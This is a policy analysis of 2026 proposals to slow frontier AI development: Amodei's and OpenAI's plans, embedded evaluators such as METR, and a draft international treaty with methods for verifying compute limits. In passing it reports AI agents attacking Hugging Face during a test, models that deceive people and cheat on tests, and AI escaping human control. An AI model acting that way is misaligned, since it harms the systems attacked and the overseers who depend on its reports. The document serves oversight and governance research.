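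The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them. They don't ask anyone to slow down. The request is modest enough for people with different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world is in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, looks forward to the benefits of an intelligence explosion and wants tools to pace only "the riskiest capabilities".

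They also disagree about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants the companies to start designing the tools before the US government gets involved. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing works only if it is international, and warns that a bad version could make things worse. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who isn't American, thinks an American-backed effort is essential to the liberties of the free world, and seems to want the United States to lead. Gao wants everyone to stop racing.

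These people gave up very little by signing. But several of them help decide how fast their companies move, so outsiders can fairly ask what they have done with that power since July.

### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei went further than he had in June and asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons are the recent speed-up in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of equally badly aligned agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

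He also explains why he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for one. He writes that researchers could have learned little from the models of the time, just as nobody could learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and cheat on tests, so researchers can study those behaviours. This argument is reasonable for alignment research but less convincing for government, since officials could have spent the three years since then learning to inspect data centres, which doesn't require advanced models.

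His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
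3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. That step doesn't slow anything down, but Amodei considers it the key to the second, because companies can't inspect one another's work and need someone to tell them whether their rivals are holding back. The third step, the vaguest, would have America keep its controls on chip exports while negotiating, so Amodei is asking China to accept limits without offering it chips in return.

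Later in September, Altman and Amodei addressed governments, including China's, at the UN Security Council. Constantin reports that Altman asked countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes a 14 September post in which he had named two ways AI could go very badly. People could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company. Shared standards might help with the first risk, but they wouldn't do much about the second unless they also limited who could own the most powerful systems.

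### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination in his second step are legally difficult. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to produce less as illegal, whatever its purpose, and executives can go to prison for making one. If Altman, Amodei and Hassabis privately agreed to release no frontier models for six months, a prosecutor could call that a cartel restricting supply.

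Arguing in court that competition is dangerous might not help. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from submitting competing bids because it feared that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the judges refused to reconsider whether it was good for engineers.

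Regulators have also objected to agreements that slow down technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. These cases aren't quite parallel to an AI slowdown, because the carmakers were holding back a safety technology rather than a dangerous one, but lawyers at a company like Google would still consider them.

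Antitrust law still allows each company to slow down on its own, and American courts protect companies that lobby together for a law. Courts are also more lenient towards common technical standards than towards agreements to produce less. A private agreement in which one company says it will wait if the other does is legally risky, but a developer afraid of being overtaken wants that assurance most.

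Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle. The Justice Department can announce in advance that it won't challenge a particular agreement, though customers could still sue. Congress can grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the companies some protection from antitrust suits. Officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. But the simplest solution is a law requiring every company to slow down, because then the companies don't need an agreement with one another.

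### A speed limit for self-improvement

Amodei asked for such a law on 30 November. Amodei calls his second essay "an early outline", and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before releasing it, and report serious incidents.
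2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After a company trains a much more capable model, it waits 60 to 90 days before using that model to advance the next one. A qualified agency can extend the wait. Safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

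The first three principles extend what Amodei proposed in June. They would catch some dangers earlier. A check before release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, for example, because the attack happened during a test. The fourth and fifth principles are about pace.

The waiting period targets full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no people involved. It would prevent a new model from contributing to the next one for at least 60 days, so there could be at most six rounds of this feedback a year, or four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. Amodei admits this is much shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

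The wait would probably have little effect on companies now, because they already need months to train a frontier model and the previous model could keep working in the meantime. It would matter far more if AI cut those months to days. The limit would therefore do more to restrain a sudden acceleration than to slow today's progress.

A company might get around the wait in two ways. It could improve its models in many small steps, none big enough to count as "much more capable", though this wouldn't work if the agency measured the total improvement since the last wait. It could also describe research as safety work when the results would make models more capable too. That description could sometimes be honest. For example, training models on human judgements began as safety research and led to ChatGPT.

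In his fifth principle, Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power. Capability is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, whereas a regulator can count chips before training starts. To block a training run, the agency would have to predict what the model could do. Amodei suggests no thresholds and would leave them to the agency.

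How much these rules would help China depends on how much they would slow American companies. Amodei puts America's lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the rules delayed each new generation of American models by a full 90 days and didn't delay China's, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. The real loss would be smaller because American companies could keep using older models, but a waiting period that applies only to them can't continue indefinitely without his third step. thezvi notes that Amodei thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

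Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* acknowledges that his plan is more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but reports AI safety experts' objection that it wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar replied to the essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". His ban would apply regardless of a company's test results, whereas Amodei's law would let a company build superintelligence if it moved slowly enough and satisfied the regulator at each threshold.

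### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's plan. They want frontier companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

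Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI that did exactly what people wanted might escape their control if they could no longer understand it. Amodei's essays mostly leave this important point aside. A minister who signs everything her adviser gives her without being able to follow his reasoning isn't really governing. In a post that Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes, Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

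OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, together with other tests. The idea comes from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose essay of 22 November News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises. Suppose a model reads a text in N pieces, and let pᵢ be the probability that it gave to the piece that actually came next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

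A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor has one of 1, so lower is better. Researchers like the measure because it changes smoothly as models improve and doesn't depend on a fixed list of exam questions.

But two companies can get different perplexity scores from equally good models. Suppose both models give every correct word a one-in-eight chance. If one company counts whole words, its model scores 8. If the other splits each word into three pieces, its model scores 2, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The companies could solve this by agreeing on one text and one way of counting. The harder problem is that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could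 therefore make its system much more capable without changing its score.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that people predict text worse than even quite small language models. AI overtook humans by this measure years ago, when it could barely write a working program. The scores may show how fast models are improving, but somebody would still have to decide which score counts as "too much smarter than us".

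OpenAI proposes basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is sensible, since the company finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Those are the parts of an agreement that would persuade a frightened competitor to slow down.

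### Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Hassabis's plans are more ambitious and less specific. Besides proposing a research centre modelled on CERN, he suggested in 2025 that the world would need a monitoring agency like the IAEA and a "technical UN" in which many countries would decide how to use AI systems. In January 2026 he said he would support a pause if everyone joined, which fits those plans but doesn't oblige Google to do anything until everyone has joined.

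Mark Zuckerberg's proposal concerns how companies divide their computing power. Such a rule could shift a company's chips away from building the next model, but it would slow research only if the total number of chips were also limited. If a company must reserve half its chips for customers and then doubles its total, the number left for research also doubles.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares the four proposals that come closest to a set of rules.

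| | OpenAI, May 2023 | Amodei, June 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Large projects anywhere | Developers of models above a computing threshold, in the US first | American frontier companies | Frontier companies that agree |
| What is limited | Yearly growth in capability, and release | Release | Training, internal use and release, and use of new models to build successors | How far AI exceeds people |
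| What triggers a limit | Size or capability of the project | A failed test in one of four areas | A much more capable model, an unacceptable risk, or a threshold passed without matching safety | A threshold passed without enough safeguards |
| Who checks | An international agency | A government agency or licensed testers | The same, plus embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| Is China included? | In principle | Not in the initial coalition | Only through separate talks | Not specified |
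| What the proposer gives up first | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | A delay of at least six weeks, a 14-day wait, and access for evaluators | Its perplexity scores |

Of these rules, only the yearly cap OpenAI proposed in 2023 and Amodei's waiting period would slow a developer whose models passed every test. The thresholds in both November plans would slow a developer whose safety work fell behind, which may happen often, but would not limit one that could satisfy whoever was checking. Amodei's June plan is a testing regime.

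Of the four proposals, only the 2023 one was international from the start, and OpenAI made it when superintelligence seemed further away. The November plans are more practical, but they address the fear of competition between American companies. A law for those companies would let Anthropic stop worrying about OpenAI, but it wouldn't ease either company's worries about China.

### What the companies have done so far

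Anthropic has kept a good part of its promise about evaluators. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to tell the public that a model is too dangerous to use.

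METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models. It takes no payment from the companies, but they give it access to their models and credits for running them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's team received employee-like access to Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can remove certain narrow kinds of information from what METR publishes, but it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction.

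Most of Anthropic's evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

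METR published two reports on 5 November that give some idea of what this kind of access can achieve. They came from an earlier arrangement, separate from the embedded evaluators, in which METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up seemed to come from AI itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

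An evaluator that publicly disagrees with the company it studies is doing its job. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He may well be right, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing, and readers can't tell from a redacted report which is the case. A government agency that could read the full report would solve much of this problem.

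Most of the year in which the doubling occurred came before Amodei's September essay, so it doesn't prove that he broke his word about slowing down. Since the essay, Anthropic has postponed training its next model. Diario TI reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. But Amodei calls these measures experiments and doesn't promise to make them permanent.

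UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has promised to admit embedded evaluators, but thezvi thinks neither company is giving them all the access it promised. OpenAI has also published its perplexity scores. This is a real concession, but OpenAI calculates them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

The companies' lobbying is harder to reconcile with their essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative framework released with the June essay, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. In October, a draft bill of Anthropic's that would have overridden state laws became public. The bill could satisfy the June condition if its federal rules were strict enough, but it is difficult to reconcile with Amodei's November essay,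 in which he wrote that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight regardless of what Amodei writes.

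## What a binding agreement would contain and how it could be checked

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt to write a treaty, drafting fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and think nobody should be building superintelligence yet. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign. But the draft is useful even to people who want a milder agreement, which would need many of the same checks.

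### What the draft forbids

Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the working rules limit computing power. Engineers measure the computation needed to train a model by counting arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and a developer can estimate the total before training starts.

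Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would not. The limit for new models is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, exceeded it about threefold. People could keep using existing models, and officials could allow bigger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

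An Executive Council would run the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A technical body would keep registers, send out inspectors and adjust the limits, subject to either country's veto. Other countries would have a reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, doesn't belong to the UN, but it already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants through an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

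### Finding the chips

The draft measures computing power in H100s, after an Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could visit. The limit makes sense because of how long a small cluster takes to train a model:

time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 running efficiently does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, so 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table shows how quickly bigger clusters reach these totals and when officials should have registered the clusters under the draft's timetable.

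| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably hard | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Hard | Year 2 |

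A hundred thousand H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling. They need substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph, and they give off a lot of heat. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Governments would have to find clusters that small through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians. The draft gives countries 120 days to bring every covered cluster into declared buildings, which looks unrealistic because its own timetable allows two years to find the smallest ones. The paper also estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

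New chips are easier to track. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of those chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could track most AI chips from production to the data centre, although China is building its own supply chain. The Council could also cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

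### Checking what the chips do

The same chips can do legal or illegal work. Under the draft, a company could use them to answer customers' questions with an old model but not to train a large new one, so inspectors need to know what the chips are computing.

Cameras and guarded gates can show whether anyone adds, removes or swaps chips in a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of what enters and leaves as highly feasible within two years. Cameras are already standard there, though foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own.

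Electricity use can reveal more. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around one AI chip's power cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

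That is impressive for a prototype, but the test covered one chip and a very small model, and nobody tailored their cheating to fool the detector. The method also fails if the recording of permitted work is incomplete or dishonest. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with its own detector and the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

Other methods are still only proposals. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a cluster. The device would record a short digital fingerprint of the traffic, and inspectors could later ask for some of the data and check that it matched the fingerprint. They had not yet built a demonstration device, but expected that building one would take a small team of engineers a few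 months.

Controls could also be built into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chips that would slow down or stop unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. It also describes a system, not yet prototyped, in which several parties would have to approve a training run with cryptographic keys. Scher and colleagues expect that chip controls strong enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Until then, their draft would require on-site inspectors, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors couldn't determine.

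Approving a legal training run is simpler. Suppose a company wants to use 10²³ FLOP. It reports the run and gives inspectors supervised access to its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both countries must agree in writing before training starts. During training, the company saves copies of the model, which officials can ask to see. Officials can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities, and can repeat part of the training to check whether the declared code and data turn one saved copy into the next.

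Inspectors don't need to repeat all of a declared run. If a company falsified 5% of the segments (an invented figure) and inspectors repeated 50 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But this method would not detect a run that the company never declared.

### Secret projects

To find undeclared projects, the draft relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Members would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and confidentiality contracts wouldn't apply to their reports. The draft doesn't offer money, because governments might see that as paying people to betray their country. But rewards can work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

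Whistleblowers are a better defence against a large secret project than against a few researchers with a good idea. If each of 300 people on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With five people, it is about 5%. The 1% is invented, and a government would pick people who seemed unlikely to talk.

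Intelligence agencies would study satellite images, intercept messages and look for payments to rent chips. The technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments, since neither is likely to trust an international agency's word alone. A country that was suspicious of a site could request a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

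However, the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. This is a serious weakness in the draft, because a refusal would look suspicious without settling whether the country had broken the agreement. The procedure is modelled on one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the host no right to refuse, though no country has ever requested such an inspection.

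### Better algorithms weaken the limit

A fixed computing limit gets looser as algorithms improve. Historically, the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² after about 4.2 years, so anybody could train it without telling inspectors. Training it on sixteen H100s would take two years now but less than a month in three years. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

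*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic improvements dramatically. About half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and eight is half the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. However, some of the most important ideas show their value only in large experiments.

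The draft agreement also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. Officials could ban such research or allow it under monitoring. Researchers could keep working on specific applications such as drug discovery, as long as their work didn't make AI more capable in general.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, lists 28 verification measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Resident auditors could watch the work at known AI companies, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. To keep trade secrets private, an AI could screen a company's code and report only possible violations, but inspectors would need proof that it had screened all the code. Staff could also regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was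 going on, which would take little effort but wouldn't stop a determined liar.

A ban would deter many people even without inspections. Scher's self-described guess is that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Inspectors could also make secret discoveries less useful. Someone who found a better method using a few hidden chips would still want a large cluster to exploit it, and inspectors there would look for unfamiliar methods.

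Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and it gets worse as AI improves. As long as AI research requires human experts, governments can keep track of them, since there are probably only tens of thousands. Once AI can do the research itself, a cheater needs only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model.

The draft agreement assumes that the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance AI research, but METR's November findings about Anthropic suggest that newer ones can. If existing models can do forbidden research, inspectors have to check what people ask them to do as well as what new models people train. Checking requests would intrude much more on ordinary users' privacy, and Scher and colleagues warn that it might become impossible.

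The table sorts the main methods by how developed they are.

| What inspectors want to know | In use for similar purposes | Prototype or adaptable tool | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Satellites, sales records, site inspections | Location tracking through chip software | Tracking that a government couldn't defeat |
| What the chips are doing | Cameras, resident inspectors | Sensors on power cables | Fingerprints of data traffic, shared keys |
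| What researchers are doing | Interviews, whistleblower rewards, signed statements | AI review of code | Complete monitoring of what people ask models to do |

Any of these measures could be misused. A system that interviews scientists, reads their code and reviews their papers before publication could also help a government silence its critics. The draft accepts this risk on the grounds that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

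### What if a great power cheats?

The draft's penalties escalate from sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against another member's justified and proportionate strike. The threat of a strike might deter a small country, but it is hard to believe that China would bomb a data centre in Texas, or that the United States would accept it if China did. Between those two countries, the most credible penalty for a violation is that the other side would resume the AI race.

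The first proposal to control nuclear weapons failed partly over this problem. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

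The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Baruch's plan would have left America with the bomb for years while foreign inspectors worked on Soviet territory, and Stalin already had a bomb project. America didn't want to disarm based on a promise it couldn't check. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

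The AI draft avoids part of Baruch's mistake because it would impose the same limits on both countries at once, even though America would lose its lead. Amodei's September plan is closer to Baruch's, since America would keep its chip controls while it negotiated. The draft deals with the veto by giving one to both countries, which would make the agreement easier to sign but harder to enforce.

Later arms control was less ambitious and much more successful. The IAEA, founded in 1957, now monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could wait at the gates of former missile factories, weigh vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. Inspectors also carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both countries'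 nuclear arsenals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries declared 97 weapons factories, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

Inspections made a difference. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it but ran a large secret weapons programme, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. But inspections did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. And 41 years passed between Baruch's speech and the missile treaty of 1987, far longer than most people who worry about superintelligence think we have.

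### Chips, models and plutonium

Large AI projects are in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear ones. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity to attract notice. Few companies can make the chips. A hidden stock of chips also loses its value within a few years as they go out of date, while plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

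Chips are harder to monitor than plutonium. They do ordinary work for banks, hospitals and film studios, and people can rent them from another country over the internet. Plutonium's radioactivity helps inspectors detect it, but a chip gives off nothing that distinguishes legal from illegal calculations, except perhaps small changes in its power use. The computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability also shrinks threefold every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not.

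Finished models are much harder to control. Nuclear inspectors can compare how much material a plant received with how much it holds, and investigate if some is missing. That kind of check wouldn't reveal a stolen copy of a model, because the original stays in place. The copy can also run on far fewer chips than it took to train the model. This is a strong reason to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, as the draft tries to do.

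Research is the hardest of the three to monitor. Nuclear weapons research eventually requires reactors or enrichment plants, but a few people can test some AI ideas with chips that fit in a cupboard. In this respect AI research is more like biology, where the international ban on weapons has no inspectors.

### What each kind of agreement would reveal

Governments and companies will tolerate some inspections more readily than others, so it matters what each kind of agreement requires them to disclose.

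| Agreement | What parties have to reveal | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards | Test results and access to finished models | A model that nobody submits for testing |
| Pacing | How capable unreleased models are, when training starts, and how companies use new models in research | Progress in many small steps |
| Ban above a computing limit | Where the chips are, what they do, the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and some researchers' work | Small hidden clusters |
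| Joint project | The project's models and methods to its members, plus enough about outside chips to prevent rival projects | Members who take what they learn and leave |

Common standards require the least disclosure, but they don't stop anyone from racing in private. A ban affects the most people, but in one way it is less intrusive for frontier companies than pacing, because inspectors need to establish that a large training run didn't happen. Pacing requires them to know how good a company's unreleased models are and how fast they are improving. Companies guard that information closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

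A joint project reveals the most to other countries. If American and Chinese engineers built one system together, each government would learn how it worked, and both would still have to stop everyone else from building another. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) adds that such a project might become more powerful than some of the countries that created it.

Countries could start with small disclosures and add more. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages. In the first, America and China declare some uses of AI off limits, such as being the first to use AI in a cyberattack on power grids or hospitals, and start tracking chips. In the second, they open secure communication channels, tell each other where their data centres are and what their most important AI systems can do, and give notice of large training runs, without handing over models or algorithms. In the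 third, they test inspection methods and negotiate limits, and in the fourth the full agreement takes effect. The last two stages are for making superintelligence safe and then building it.

This is a sensible way to build trust, but it takes time. The authors warn that delay would give chips and know-how more time to spread, and governments more time to build secret data centres. Their list of possible failures also includes countries that never join and new kinds of AI that need few chips.

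### When should the limit end?

A limit on computing power is a stand-in for the actual goal of AI that won't kill people or leave them powerless, so the parties need a way to decide when they can safely raise the limit. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defines exactly what would count as success, and that mostly they set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

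The conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative about safety. Everyone can agree that five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then. A consensus among experts would be more informative, but governments would argue about who counted as an expert and what to ask them. A few years without accidents would be weak evidence, because the AI in use during the limit would be less powerful than the AI that followed.

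Finke recommends a limit that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. This favours anyone who wants to race, because a government could reject every proposal, refuse an extension and wait for the limit to end. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it has no end date and both America and China would have to agree to relax it. Either could therefore keep it in force even after AI had become safe.

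They also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, because that is about how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre and start to catch up. The draft requires twelve months, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. That would protect everyone else, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China complying.

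When a limit ends, AI might improve very suddenly. If chip production continued during a five-year pause and total computing power doubled every six months, there would be about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much computing power at the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the speed of AI research grows with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, research would restart about 32 times as fast as when it stopped, and a year's progress at the pre-pause pace would take about 11 days. If algorithms had also kept improving threefold a year, developers could do even more with the same chips.

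A jump wouldn't always increase the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a pause early in a period of rapid progress can reduce it, because developers then spend less time at each dangerous level. In the paper's model, a pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk. But the benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that going twice as fast is only twice as dangerous. If people lose control much more easily when AI changes quickly, even an early pause could increase the total risk.

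More computing power also makes a pause harder to maintain, because a country that cheats can catch up sooner and the other country has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both are well short of the five-year pause between America and China that the AI Futures Project has proposed. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that an agreement that limits training but not chip production might not last.

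A cap on chip production, which the draft allows, would help with both problems. Governments could also raise the limit on training runs gradually after a pause. If computing power had grown a thousandfold during the pause and the limit rose tenfold each year, developers would need three years to use all of it. That would give inspectors time to test each generation of models before allowing the next.

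## What governments have accepted so far

Companies can bind only themselves, and only until they change their minds, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. If all five frontier developers agreed to stop, some of their engineers could still found a sixth company, or a government could hire them for a military project. Companies also can't cap chip production, inspect a rival's data centre or punish anyone who cheats. Only governments can do these things, so an international limit needs states to authorise it, enforce it at home and join it.

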